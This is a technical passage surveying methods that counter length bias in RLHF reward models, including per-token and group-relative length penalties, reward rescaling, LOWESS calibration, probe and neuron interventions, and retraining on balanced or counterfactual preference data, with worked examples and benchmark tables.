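N is roughly the average length of the starting policy's responses, and σ is a running average of the standard deviation of scores in each batch. A response of N tokens receives no penalty, and one of 2N tokens loses one σ. Doubling every score also doubles the penalty. However, σ covers all the prompts in a batch. In the example of prompts A and B, it is three times the within-prompt standard deviation, so a response of 2N tokens would lose three within-prompt standard deviations.

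This penalty failed on WebGPT and Stack, where the score did not rise during training. On RLCD, the third dataset, responses averaged 72 tokens, compared with 94 under standard PPO and 59 before training, but AI judges preferred them to standard PPO's in only 44% of comparisons. Penalising only the tokens beyond a threshold failed similarly. The researchers also tried replacing overlong responses with random others from the batch. This worked only on WebGPT, where responses averaged 127 tokens and had a 48% win rate against standard PPO.

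The failure on WebGPT is easy to understand, since only 2% of the ordinary gain in score there came from anything other than length. The failure on Stack is harder to explain, because 53% of the gain there came from other sources.

*ODIN* uses a constant α instead, tuning it between 0.00005 and 0.001 with PPO and between 0.000001 and 0.001 with ReMax. With both algorithms, the penalty raised the best win score at a given response length. Retraining the reward model to separate quality from length raised it further, even though the best penalty results were chosen from more runs.

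Eight students compared answers from the two approaches at three matched lengths. They also favoured the retrained reward model at every length, by the widest margin for the longest answers. This may be because a constant penalty per token can remove only a straight-line relation between score and length. In the earlier example, responses of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens score 0, 2, 3, 2 and 0. With α at 0.01, the rewards are −1, 0, 0, −2 and −5, so a policy that usually writes 100 tokens still gains by writing 200 or 300.

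### Why a fixed price suits some prompts badly

Group methods such as RLOO and GRPO subtract the average penalty for each prompt, so with a fixed α, long answers do no harm by themselves. The harm comes from differences in length between answers to the same prompt. If α is 0.005 per token, shortening a 50-token answer by a fifth reduces the penalty by 0.05 points, while shortening an 800-token tutorial by a fifth reduces it by 0.8. The policy is under 16 times as much pressure to cut the tutorial, even if the last fifth of it is useful.

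Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, penalised a small reasoning model's correct answers to mathematics problems if they ran beyond a fixed limit of about 4,000 tokens. Accuracy on MATH500 hardly changed (86.5%, against 87.2% without the limit), but accuracy on the harder AIME 2024 problems fell from 41.0% to 32.5%.

A fixed α also becomes unsuitable during training, because the relation between score and length shifts as the policy changes. Early on, an extra token might add 0.01 points to the score by supplying missing detail. Later, when answers are already complete, it might add only 0.002. An α of 0.005 per token would be too weak to stop answers growing at first, but strong enough to make the policy shorten them later.

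### Comparing lengths within a group

A length penalty can compare each response with others to the same prompt instead of applying one fixed rate to all prompts. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes such a penalty for groups of 16 responses. Length had risen quickly during RLHF, mostly in the reasoning, but the judge graded only the final answers. Its bias toward long text therefore can't have directly rewarded the longer reasoning. NVIDIA suggests that the policy reasoned for longer because this improved its grades, as happens in mathematics, although chat prompts seldom need long reasoning.

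The method treats reasoning and answer separately. For each part, it computes

w = 1 − (length − shortest in group) / (longest in group − shortest in group),

which is 1 for the shortest and 0 for the longest. It then subtracts the group's average w, so that the adjustments add up to zero, and sets

reward = judge's score + 0.5 × centred w (reasoning) + 0.5 × centred w (answer).

For three responses with reasoning of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, w is 1, 0.75 and 0, and the adjustments to the judge's 1-to-5 grades are +0.21, +0.08 and −0.29. Centring the adjustments keeps the average reward readable in training logs but does not change GRPO's advantages.

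These adjustments apply to good and bad responses alike, but a second bonus depends on quality. The response with the shortest reasoning gets another 0.5 only if its judge's score reaches the group's 80th percentile. If it falls short, no response gets that bonus. The same rule applies to the response with the shortest answer. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training, with no loss of accuracy, when both parts of the method were used together.

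Dividing by the range has a drawback. If every response in a group takes between 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, those 10 tokens cost as much as the 4,000 in the example above. Li and colleagues found a similar fault in an earlier method that divides length differences by their standard deviation within the group. On easy problems, where the lengths are nearly equal, a few tokens made a large difference to the reward. Accuracy on MATH500 dropped to 76.0% with a weak penalty and 60.5% with a stronger one, while accuracy on AIME 2024 held steady. Asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, the model wrote one line of working and answered −2i. (The correct answer is −2 + 7i.)

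### Group Relative Reward Rescaling

Li and colleagues propose dividing the reward instead of subtracting from it:

reward = R / (1 + α × length / average length in group).

R is the reward before the length adjustment. For chat, it is the PAR reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The average length, unlike the range or standard deviation of the lengths, doesn't shrink towards zero when the responses become similar in length.

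They choose α so that a response with the group's highest R and average length would still have an adjusted reward at least equal to the group's average. They try several values at the start of training and keep the largest one that meets this condition in nearly every group, for example 99.9% of them. They leave out groups in which every response has the highest R, because those groups can't meet the condition unless all the lengths are equal.

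They trained two Qwen3 models, with reasoning switched off, on prompts from a dataset of human preferences. Lengths are in tokens.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Length | AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, starting policy | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1% | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9% | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, rescaling | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1% | 859 |
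| Qwen3-8B, starting policy | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2% | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5% | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8% | 765 |

On Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO doubled the length of Arena-Hard answers, while rescaling left the length almost unchanged and scored 2.2 points higher. These scores aren't adjusted for length, so a judge that prefers long answers would have favoured plain GRPO. The lead is too small to show that rescaling produces better answers, but rescaling clearly didn't make them much worse.

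The α for chat was only 0.00133, compared with 0.33 for mathematics, so a response of twice the average length loses 0.13% more of its reward than an average one. This penalty is negligible near the reference score, but PAR's sigmoid flattens at high scores. Going from 7 to 8 points above the reference adds only 0.0006 to R, which is less than the penalty for doubling the length. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies the small differences that remain.

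This would explain why responses first grew and then shrank in these runs. It also means a suitable α depends on the reward model's scale, because a model with smaller score gaps would take longer to reach the flat part of the curve.

### Adding and multiplying on the same group

The table compares the two forms on four responses with an average length of 300 tokens. The additive form subtracts 0.2 × length/300 from R, and the multiplicative form divides R by 1 + 0.5 × length/300. With these coefficients, lengthening a response with an R of 0.9 from 200 to 400 tokens lowers its reward by about 0.13 under either form. Advantages are rewards minus the group mean, with no division by the standard deviation.

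| Response | Length | R | Advantage, no penalty | Advantage, additive | Advantage, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, short | 200 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Fair, long | 400 | 0.45 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Poor, long | 400 | 0.20 | −0.21 | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Very poor, short | 200 | 0.10 | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.21 |

The additive form discourages the poor response more than the very poor one, because the very poor response's shorter length reduces its penalty by more than its lower quality reduces its reward. The multiplicative form keeps them in order, since it takes little away from a response with little reward. In a group where every response earns 0, an additive penalty would make the advantages depend only on length, whereas a multiplicative one would leave them all at zero.

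Li and colleagues found that additive penalties of every strength they tried quickly shortened responses and lowered the task reward. Training also collapsed with Kimi k1.5's additive penalty, which uses the same range formula as NVIDIA's. The chat results are weaker evidence about multiplication, because when R is near 1 and α is as small as 0.00133, dividing R by 1 + α × relative length is almost the same as subtracting α × relative length from it.

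The effect of a multiplicative penalty depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 1 to every R in the table would make the multiplicative form reverse the order of the two poor responses as well. When rewards are negative, it favours longer responses, because dividing −2 by a larger number gives a result closer to zero. Raw reward-model scores therefore need a reference score and a bound before a multiplicative penalty is applied.

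*GIFT* (Wang, 2025) divides the reward by the square root of the response's length, which has the same problem if scores can be negative. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses still averaged 4,291 tokens, compared with 2,203 under GRPO. The penalty may not be the cause, since Wang's training objective differs from GRPO's and includes a term that favours longer responses.

### Letting quality set the sign

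Both penalties in the table turn the fair, long response from slightly encouraged to slightly discouraged. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, argue that a length penalty should never do this. They applied rescaling with an α of 0.3 to stored responses and counted how often an advantage changed sign. The sign changed for 5.1% of responses with a learned reward model, 11.5% with an AI judge and 18.6% with a rubric. When they converted the same rewards to 0 or 1, the average rate fell from 11.7% to 0.3%. Graded rewards often leave responses so close to the group mean that a small adjustment can push them across it.

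Their method computes the advantages from quality alone, then adds a bonus to some of them:

advantage = quality advantage + λ × h.

A response receives the bonus only if it has a positive quality advantage and is shorter than the average length of all such responses in its group. The factor h grows in proportion to how far the response falls below that average and reaches its maximum of 1 at half the average length. The bonus is never negative, so every advantage keeps its sign.

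For each group, the strength λ is 0.3 to 0.6 times the gap between the highest reward and the 25th percentile. The multiple is larger when the favoured responses have nearly equal rewards, so brevity counts for more in those groups. In the group above, the good, short response is a third shorter than the average favoured response, so h is 0.67. With λ at 0.30, its advantage rises from 0.49 to 0.69, and the other three advantages don't change.

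Weng and colleagues compared the methods on two open models, choosing settings that made responses 32% to 34% shorter than those from training on quality alone. Scores are averages over an instruction-following benchmark and two parts of Arena-Hard. The last column shows the share of the gain from quality-only training that each method kept.

| Model and training | Average score | Average length (tokens) | Gain kept |
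|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, starting policy | 20.5 | 3,792 | |
| Qwen3-4B, quality only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, rescaling | 29.2 | 2,824 | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, NVIDIA's penalty | 29.1 | 2,877 | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, quality sets the sign | 32.3 | 2,845 | 102.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, starting policy | 43.0 | 6,571 | |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, quality only | 60.3 | 7,199 | 100% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, rescaling | 55.1 | 4,780 | 70.2% |
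| GLM-4.7-Flash, NVIDIA's penalty | 54.8 | 4,935 | 68.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, quality sets the sign | 60.0 | 4,904 | 98.4% |

On Qwen3-4B, the new method beat both other methods with each of three random seeds. But the comparison may be unfair to rescaling, which might do better in its original set-up. The α of 0.3 is more than 200 times the value Li and colleagues used for chat. Weng and colleagues also measured scores relative to the group's median and halved them before the sigmoid, which keeps the rewards away from the flat part of the curve. They didn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

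Sign changes explain only part of the difference. When the researchers kept rescaling but set every reversed advantage to zero, the share of the gain retained rose from 75.5% to 86.8%, and responses stayed about as short. Their own method also did worse without its other parts, retaining 74.6% of the gain when below-average responses could earn the bonus too and 82.0% with a fixed λ.

On Arena-Hard's hard prompts, adjusting for length shrinks the gain from quality-only training. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 15.6 to 21.0 without the adjustment, but only from 15.0 to 16.6 with it. The new method's adjusted score was 17.3, which is within the margin of error of 16.6, and NVIDIA's penalty scored 16.9. The three methods are therefore closer on these prompts than their averages suggest. On creative writing, the new method still clearly outscored the other two methods.

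Stronger settings still reduce quality. When the new method made responses 46% shorter, it kept 74% of the gain, compared with 54% for NVIDIA's penalty at a similar length.

Keeping the sign of the advantage makes sense only if the reward model gets that sign right. On prompt A, where scores rise with length, only the 200-token response has a positive advantage. It sets the average by itself, so it receives no bonus and the method corrects nothing. Weng and colleagues accept this limit and treat a faulty reward as a separate problem. Their method suits a reward model that scores quality accurately and a policy that produces longer responses than necessary. Unlike a subtracted penalty, it can't reverse the ranking when the reward model scores long answers too highly.

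## Estimating the length effect and subtracting it from the scores

Instead of choosing a price per token, a developer can estimate how much the scores rise with length and subtract that amount. The reward model needs no retraining. The simplest version fits a straight line to a set of scored responses and uses

corrected score = score − slope × length.

The result depends on how the developer fits the line. The pooled slope across all eight responses to prompts A and B is −0.0124 points per token (a covariance of −162.5 divided by a length variance of 13,125). Subtracting this negative slope adds 0.0124 points per token to the scores, so the slope within each prompt roughly doubles, from 0.012 to 0.0244.

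Subtracting each prompt's mean score and mean length before fitting fixes this. Both prompts then have lengths of −75, −25, 25 and 75 and scores of −1, 0, 0 and 1, which gives the correct slope of 0.012. The last column shows the optimal policy's mean length on prompt A when β is 1 and the four responses start equally likely.

| Slope subtracted | Scores on prompt A | Slope that remains within prompts | Mean length on prompt A (tokens) |
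|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 0.012 | 160 |
| Pooled, −0.0124 | 4.6, 6.2, 6.9, 8.5 | 0.0244 | 182 |
| Fitted after centring, 0.012 | 3.4, 3.8, 3.2, 3.6 | 0 | 125 |

Lamparth and colleagues show that the centred slope, like the optimal policy, is unaffected by prompt offsets. Adding 4 to every score on prompt B changes the pooled slope from −0.0124 to 0.0029, but the centred slope stays at 0.012.

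Centring still produces one slope for all prompts. If extra length raises the score on open-ended questions and lowers it on arithmetic, the average slope will be wrong for both. A developer can fit separate slopes for different kinds of prompt if the audit set is large enough.

### Replacing the line with a curve

A straight line also misses curved relations. In the earlier example of responses with 100 to 500 tokens that scored 0, 2, 3, 2 and 0, the fitted slope is zero, so the correction does nothing. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead assume that

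score = quality + bias(length),

where the bias can be any function that changes slowly with length. They estimate it from the average score of responses of similar length.

Their simpler method averages the scores of all responses within a fixed distance of the target length. With a distance of 150 tokens, the local averages in the example are 1, 1.67, 2.33, 1.67 and 1, and subtracting them leaves −1, 0.33, 0.67, 0.33 and −1. The peak is lower but remains because such a wide window flattens the peak in the averages. A narrower window would follow the peak more closely but would need more responses at each length.

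Their main method, LOWESS (locally weighted scatterplot smoothing), adapts the window to the data:

1. For each response, find the fraction f of all responses that are closest to it in length.
2. Give each of these neighbours a weight of (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its distance in length and D is the distance of the furthest neighbour. A neighbour halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.67, and one 90% of the way gets 0.02.
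3. Fit a weighted straight line to the neighbours' scores and read off its value at the response's own length.
4. Measure how far each actual score is from its fitted value. Divide this distance by six times the median distance to get u, and multiply the response's weight by (1 − u²)², or by zero if u is above 1. This limits the influence of outliers.
5. Refit the lines with the new weights, and repeat steps 4 and 5 a few times.
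6. Subtract the final fitted value from each score.

Huang and colleagues measured length in characters and set f to 1/3 for large datasets and 0.9 for the 5,970 responses in RewardBench. Calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. A few hundred responses were enough for some improvement.

On RewardBench, the average score of 33 reward models rose by 3.11 points when the researchers subtracted a penalty of 0.001 per character from each reward and then applied LOWESS. LOWESS alone added 2.68 to 2.96 points, depending on f, the fraction of the data used in each fit. The gain was similar even when f was 1, so closely following the curve of reward against length seems to have mattered little on this benchmark. Five reward models got worse with LOWESS alone, by about a point at most.

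The fitted curve adjusts to the scale of the scores, which a fixed penalty does not. In a test that ranked language models by their scores, a penalty of 0.001 per character did not help Eurus-RM-7B, while LOWESS made its rankings much less sensitive to whether the language models were told to be brief or detailed.

Huang and colleagues also used calibrated scores to train policies. Two reward models scored five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt became a preference pair. The policies learned from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one without generating new responses. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2, with lengths in characters.

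| Policy and reward model | Length-controlled win rate, raw scores | Length-controlled win rate, calibrated | Length, raw scores | Length, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM (8B) | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM (8B) | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106 | 1,780 |

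Before training, Llama's responses averaged 1,967 characters and Gemma's 1,521, so calibration removed all of the growth in length for Llama and most of it for Gemma. The fixed penalty achieved much of the same gain in win rate, reaching 48.4% for Llama with GRM and 67.5% for Gemma with FsfairX.

Shinoda and colleagues repeated the comparison with FsfairX and found smaller gains. Calibration raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.3 points for both policies, but it lowered the ordinary win rate by 2.7 points for Llama and 7.2 for Gemma. The ordinary win rate may favour long answers, so the drop doesn't prove that quality fell. Scores on MT-Bench, where an AI judge rates each response from 1 to 10, also fell, by 0.2 and 0.1 points.

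DPO is an easy test for this method because the responses don't change during training. But in reinforcement learning, the policy may write responses of lengths that were rare or absent when the developer fitted the curve.

### What the calibration assumes about quality

The method works only if the true difference in quality between two responses averages zero at every pair of lengths:

E[quality(y₁) − quality(y₂) | length(y₁) = l₁, length(y₂) = l₂] = 0.

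Suppose 300-token answers really are 1 point better than 100-token answers on average, and the reward model adds another 0.5 points just for their length. The data show only the total difference of 1.5 points, so the calibration subtracts all of it, and a typical 300-token answer then scores the same as a typical 100-token one. Each corrected score measures how good a response is for its length. This is useful for choosing between responses of similar length, but the calibration also removes any real advantage that longer responses have on average.

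RewardBench violates the assumption, because the shorter response is correct in 60% of its pairs and in 90% of the pairs in its Chat Hard subset. Huang and colleagues multiplied the fitted curve by a constant γ before subtracting it, and the average RewardBench gain was largest at γ = 1.4. This value overcorrects for length, so the reward models favour short responses. Part of the 3-point gain therefore probably comes from how often the shorter response is correct in RewardBench. On preference data where people choose the longer response 58% of the time, the same correction could lower accuracy.

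The constant γ can also weaken the correction. For Llama trained with FsfairX scores, setting γ to 0.6 gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.1% and an average length of 2,194 characters, about midway between the raw and fully calibrated lengths. Huang and colleagues suggest adjusting γ when the developer has prior knowledge of how quality should vary with length, for instance because the prompts ask for concise answers. Human ratings of the audit set could provide that knowledge.

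RM-Bench doesn't favour short answers overall, because the correct responses are the elaborate ones on its easy split and the plainer ones on its hard split. A reward model that ignored style should do about equally well on both. Shinoda and colleagues compared LOWESS with the fixed penalty of 0.001 per character.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
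| FsfairX, fixed penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX, LOWESS | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| GRM (2B), none | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM (2B), fixed penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM (2B), LOWESS | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

For GRM, LOWESS almost equalised accuracy on the two splits. For FsfairX, it replaced a 39-point advantage for elaborate answers with a 20-point advantage for plain ones. FsfairX's overall accuracy didn't change, but someone who looked only at the hard split would have seen a 30-point improvement.

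LOWESS may overshoot because it pools responses to different prompts, a weakness it shares with the pooled straight line. In the tests by Fein and colleagues described earlier, LOWESS nearly eliminated the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval prompts but not the within-prompt correlation. On GSM8K, it raised the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.076 to 0.096. Centring each prompt's scores and lengths before fitting the curve would target the within-prompt relation, but neither set of experiments did this.

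### Removing a direction inside the reward model

A reward model computes its score from a hidden state, a list of several hundred or thousand numbers that represents the prompt and response. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in this space that distinguishes long answers from short ones, then remove it before the final layer computes the score. They call the direction a *linear probe*, and find it by subtracting the average hidden state of concise answers from that of verbose ones and scaling the result to length 1. If h is the hidden state of a new response and p is the probe, the corrected state is

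h − (p·h)p.

When the final layer is linear, with weights w, the corrected score is

w·h − (p·h)(w·p).

The correction is therefore the response's position along the verbose direction (p·h) multiplied by the weight the final layer gives that direction (w·p). For example, if w·p is 0.3, a verbose answer with p·h = 10 loses 3 points and a concise one with p·h = 4 loses 1.2. If w·p is negative, as it could be in a reward model that penalises verbosity, the same formula raises the verbose answer's score. Users do not have to specify the size, shape or sign of the length effect, and two responses of equal length can receive different corrections.

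The data take little work to produce. For mathematics, the researchers used the concise and expanded GSM8K answers described earlier. For open-ended prompts, they sampled 64 responses to each of 293 AlpacaEval prompts and compared the two longest with the two shortest. The second method needs no rewriting or labels, but the longest responses may also differ in content, so the probe can capture useful detail as well as verbosity.

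The next table shows how often the reward models preferred correct GSM8K answers to incorrect ones before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct answers, before and after | Verbose correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5%, 45.8% | 83.7%, 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3%, 78.9% | 67.5%, 75.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2%, 81.9% | 56.2%, 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9%, 84.5% | 71.0%, 81.4% |
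| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2%, 75.3% | 67.7%, 69.8% |

The probe removed most of the penalty on verbose answers in three of the four recent models and hardly affected accuracy on concise ones. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. After the probe removed DeBERTa's preference for length, the model did slightly worse than chance on both kinds of answer, which suggests that its scores had depended on little else.

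A single direction seems to hold most of the information about verbosity. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues trained a classifier to tell verbose hidden states from concise ones, and it was almost perfect for the four recent models. After they removed the direction it used, a second classifier scored only 0.51 to 0.66 for three of the models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.77 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, whose hidden states evidently represent verbosity in more than one direction.

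The correction slightly reduced mean accuracy on RewardBench 2, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Accuracy did not fall for the two most accurate models, but it fell by 1.9 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues report that the correction is not significantly harmful, but they allowed for a loss of up to 5 points, roughly the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

A probe from one kind of prompt can have the wrong effect on another. The GSM8K probe cut DeBERTa's pooled length correlation on RewardBench 2 from 0.611 to 0.067, but raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 0.369 to 0.441. Fein and colleagues expected an increase, because the probe corrects a penalty on long answers to mathematics prompts. But the same correction could worsen the bias on prompts where the reward model already favours long answers.

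Probes built from AlpacaEval responses reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation on other AlpacaEval prompts from 0.10 to 0.035, much lower than with LOWESS. However, both methods made best-of-N selection worse for some reward models.

### Fixing the values of individual neurons

Shinoda and colleagues intervened earlier in the network, on individual neurons. They ran 500 RewardBench examples through the reward model, recorded each neuron's activation at the last token, and correlated the activations with five features of the response: its length, its number of paragraph breaks, its number of exclamation marks, its number of bold passages, and its word overlap with the prompt. For each feature, they selected the k neurons with the most positive correlations and the k with the most negative. When the reward model scores a new response, the method sets each of these neurons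 to its median activation across the 500 examples.

The method estimates what the score would be if all responses had the same style. This works only if the selected neurons encode style and little else. Correcting a neuron that responds to both length and thoroughness would remove both signals. The method also needs preference labels, because the researchers chose k for each feature by testing 100 combinations on the same 500 examples.

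The procedure changed 1.7% of the neurons in the 2-billion-parameter GRM and 0.085% in FsfairX. It largely avoided the losses on RM-Bench's easy split that LOWESS caused, but it did little to remove length bias. FsfairX's accuracy on RewardBench pairs where the shorter response is preferred rose from 77.9% to 78.0%, and its accuracy on RM-Bench's hard split fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. GRM improved by 1.9 points on the hard split.

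Policies trained by DPO on the corrected scores had higher length-controlled win rates in all four pairings, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, though their responses were about as long as before. An ablation suggests that the smaller gains may be mostly noise. For Llama with FsfairX, the full correction raised the win rate from 37.8% to 39.5%. Leaving the length neurons out of the correction lowered it to 37.1%, but so did leaving out the neurons for exclamation marks, of which there were only 100.

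In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They find the features that respond to style by comparing differently styled versions of a response, then suppress them during scoring. This raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard split by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models while preserving overall performance. Both groups found most of the style information in the early layers of the reward models.

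### ArmoRM's correction for verbosity

ArmoRM, which served as the ground truth in several of the experiments described earlier, has a correction built in. According to *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which introduced the model, it predicts 19 separate ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The correction subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others:

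corrected rating_i = rating_i − λ_i × verbosity rating.

The developers chose each λ_i so that the corrected rating had no Spearman correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. If λ for helpfulness were 0.4, a response rated 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.8 for verbosity would have a corrected helpfulness rating of 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. A small network then weights the corrected ratings according to the prompt and adds them up.

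Because the method uses a predicted verbosity rating instead of a token count, a long answer with a low rating loses little. This is an advantage if the rating is accurate, but if it mostly tracks length, the correction is close to an ordinary length penalty. The correlation also pools responses to many prompts, so a value of zero doesn't guarantee independence within each prompt.

*reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for analysing reward models, notes that ArmoRM applies its correction through a fixed matrix. A developer could therefore recompute the λ values on the starting policy's responses, centred by prompt, without retraining the rest of the model.

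### Rescaling the corrected scores

Removing part of a score also reduces its spread. If score and length have a within-prompt correlation of ρ, subtracting the best-fitting line leaves

√(1 − ρ²)

of the within-prompt standard deviation. For the correlation of 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured on WebGPT, this is √(1 − 0.52) = 0.69. Lamparth and colleagues point out that shrinking the scores in this way acts like raising β. Here, the KL coefficient is in effect 1/0.69 = 1.44 times as strong.

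If β is large enough that the policy stays close to its starting point, the KL divergence at the optimum is approximately the within-prompt reward variance divided by 2β². Removing the length effect cuts that variance to 48% of its original value, so the KL divergence also falls by about half. The policy's responses may stay short partly because it has changed less, and a developer could wrongly attribute the whole difference in length to the correction.

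A developer can separate the two effects by dividing the corrected scores by 0.69 and keeping β the same. Subtracting the length effect leaves the gap between two equally long responses unchanged, so rescaling makes that gap 1.44 times as large as in the original scores. The policy has the same overall incentive to move as before the correction, but all of it now comes from differences other than length.

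The formula applies only to a straight line fitted within prompts. For other corrections, the developer has to measure the within-prompt standard deviation again on the audit set. In the two-prompt example, subtracting the pooled slope raises this standard deviation from 0.71 to 1.38, which has roughly the same effect as halving β. Probes can also shrink the scores a great deal. Fein and colleagues report that, in one Skywork reward model, removing a direction for expressions of uncertainty cut the average gap between preferred and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2, while the length probe reduced it only to 19.8.

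Best-of-N and the DPO experiments above use only the order of the scores, so rescaling doesn't affect them. GRPO rescales the scores automatically when it divides by each group's standard deviation. On prompt A, the correction leaves a standard deviation of 0.22, and GRPO enlarges the remaining differences so that they have as much weight as the original ones did. With PAR, the developer also has to correct the reference response's score, or the subtraction would compare scores on two different scales.

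## Retraining the reward model to rely less on length

A correction applied to finished scores can only use what the reward model has already learned. DeBERTa, for example, did no better than chance after Fein and colleagues removed its preference for length. Retraining can teach a reward model more about content. Developers can change the preference data, the architecture or the loss.

### Balancing and mixing the preference data

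The simplest change is to balance the data by length. Singhal and colleagues did so by dropping pairs, in the experiment described earlier.

They also tried *random pairing*, which adds new pairs to the data. Each pair contains a prompt's own rejected response and a preferred response to another prompt, with the on-topic response labelled as better. For example, if the prompt asks for a bread recipe, a poor recipe is labelled as better than an excellent explanation of tax law.

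The table includes the policies that they trained with PPO on each reward model.

| Dataset and training data | Accuracy | Within-prompt length correlation | Policy's average length (tokens) | Win rate against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | |
| WebGPT, balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | not reported | |
| WebGPT, random pairing | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| Stack, original | 70% | 0.55 | 257 | |
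| Stack, balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| Stack, random pairing | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| RLCD, original | 80% | 0.67 | 94 | |
| RLCD, balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD, random pairing | 80% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |

Because the longer response won 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, balancing must discard at least 11% of the pairs. Losing so little data is unlikely to lower accuracy by 9 points, so the original reward model had probably learned mostly to favour longer responses. The test labels also slightly favour longer responses, which puts any reward model that ignores length at a disadvantage.

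Random pairing kept or improved accuracy on all three datasets and cut the correlation between reward and length by a third to a half, although Singhal and colleagues didn't design it to target length. The correlation may fall because the response labelled as worse comes from the preferred responses, which tend to be longer.

The policies didn't follow the correlations closely. On RLCD, random pairing lowered the correlation to 0.43, but the policy wrote longer responses than under the original reward model and lost more comparisons. On Stack, response length hardly changed, but the win rate rose to 58%.

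Singhal and colleagues also trained only on pairs that an earlier reward model had ranked with low confidence, to remove the easy pairs that can be ranked correctly by length alone. This lowered accuracy on every dataset and left the WebGPT correlation at 0.67.

### Pairs that vary only length or only content

Balancing uses the pairs already in the dataset, where longer responses usually differ in content too. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, instead had GPT-4o-mini write *counterfactual* pairs, in which either length or content changes while the other stays the same.

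Kim and colleagues began with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was the longer one. Suppose a reference reward model scores the long answer A above the shorter answer B, and GPT-4o-mini rewrites A at B's length while keeping its meaning. If the reference model scores the rewrite below B, A's higher score apparently depended on its length, and the researchers add a training pair that labels B as better than the rewrite. They made several such rewrites of each response and counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of the comparisons flipped. By this test, 47% of the pairs were biased.

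For the biased pairs, they added a second kind of comparison. GPT-4o-mini damaged A's content, for instance by removing or replacing details, while keeping its length about the same. A was labelled better than the damaged version. The final dataset had 412,286 pairs, counting both kinds.

The labels on the shortened answers may be wrong. Kim and colleagues infer from a flip that A was worse than B, even though annotators preferred A in the original data. That inference is wrong if the annotators chose A for details that the rewrite left out. A classifier checked that each rewrite kept the original meaning, but it could have missed a lost detail.

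The table compares a standard 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA reward model, the same model after counterfactual training, and a version of *ODIN*'s two-output design that Kim and colleagues built on OpenLLaMA. The third column uses pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred a clearly shorter response. The win rates are for PPO policies against Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Accuracy, shorter response preferred | Policy's length-controlled win rate | Policy's average length |
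|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.6% | 25.0% | 24.9% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| Two outputs | 49.6% | 21.9% | 46.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |
| Counterfactual pairs | 50.6% | 27.6% | 49.3% | 37.2% | 1,118 |

Guessing would score about 50% on RewardBench, 25% on RewardBench 2 and 50% on the Chatbot Arena pairs, so all three reward models are close to chance on the general benchmarks. Counterfactual training removed a strong preference for long answers, but the retrained model showed no visible ability to judge content in these tests.

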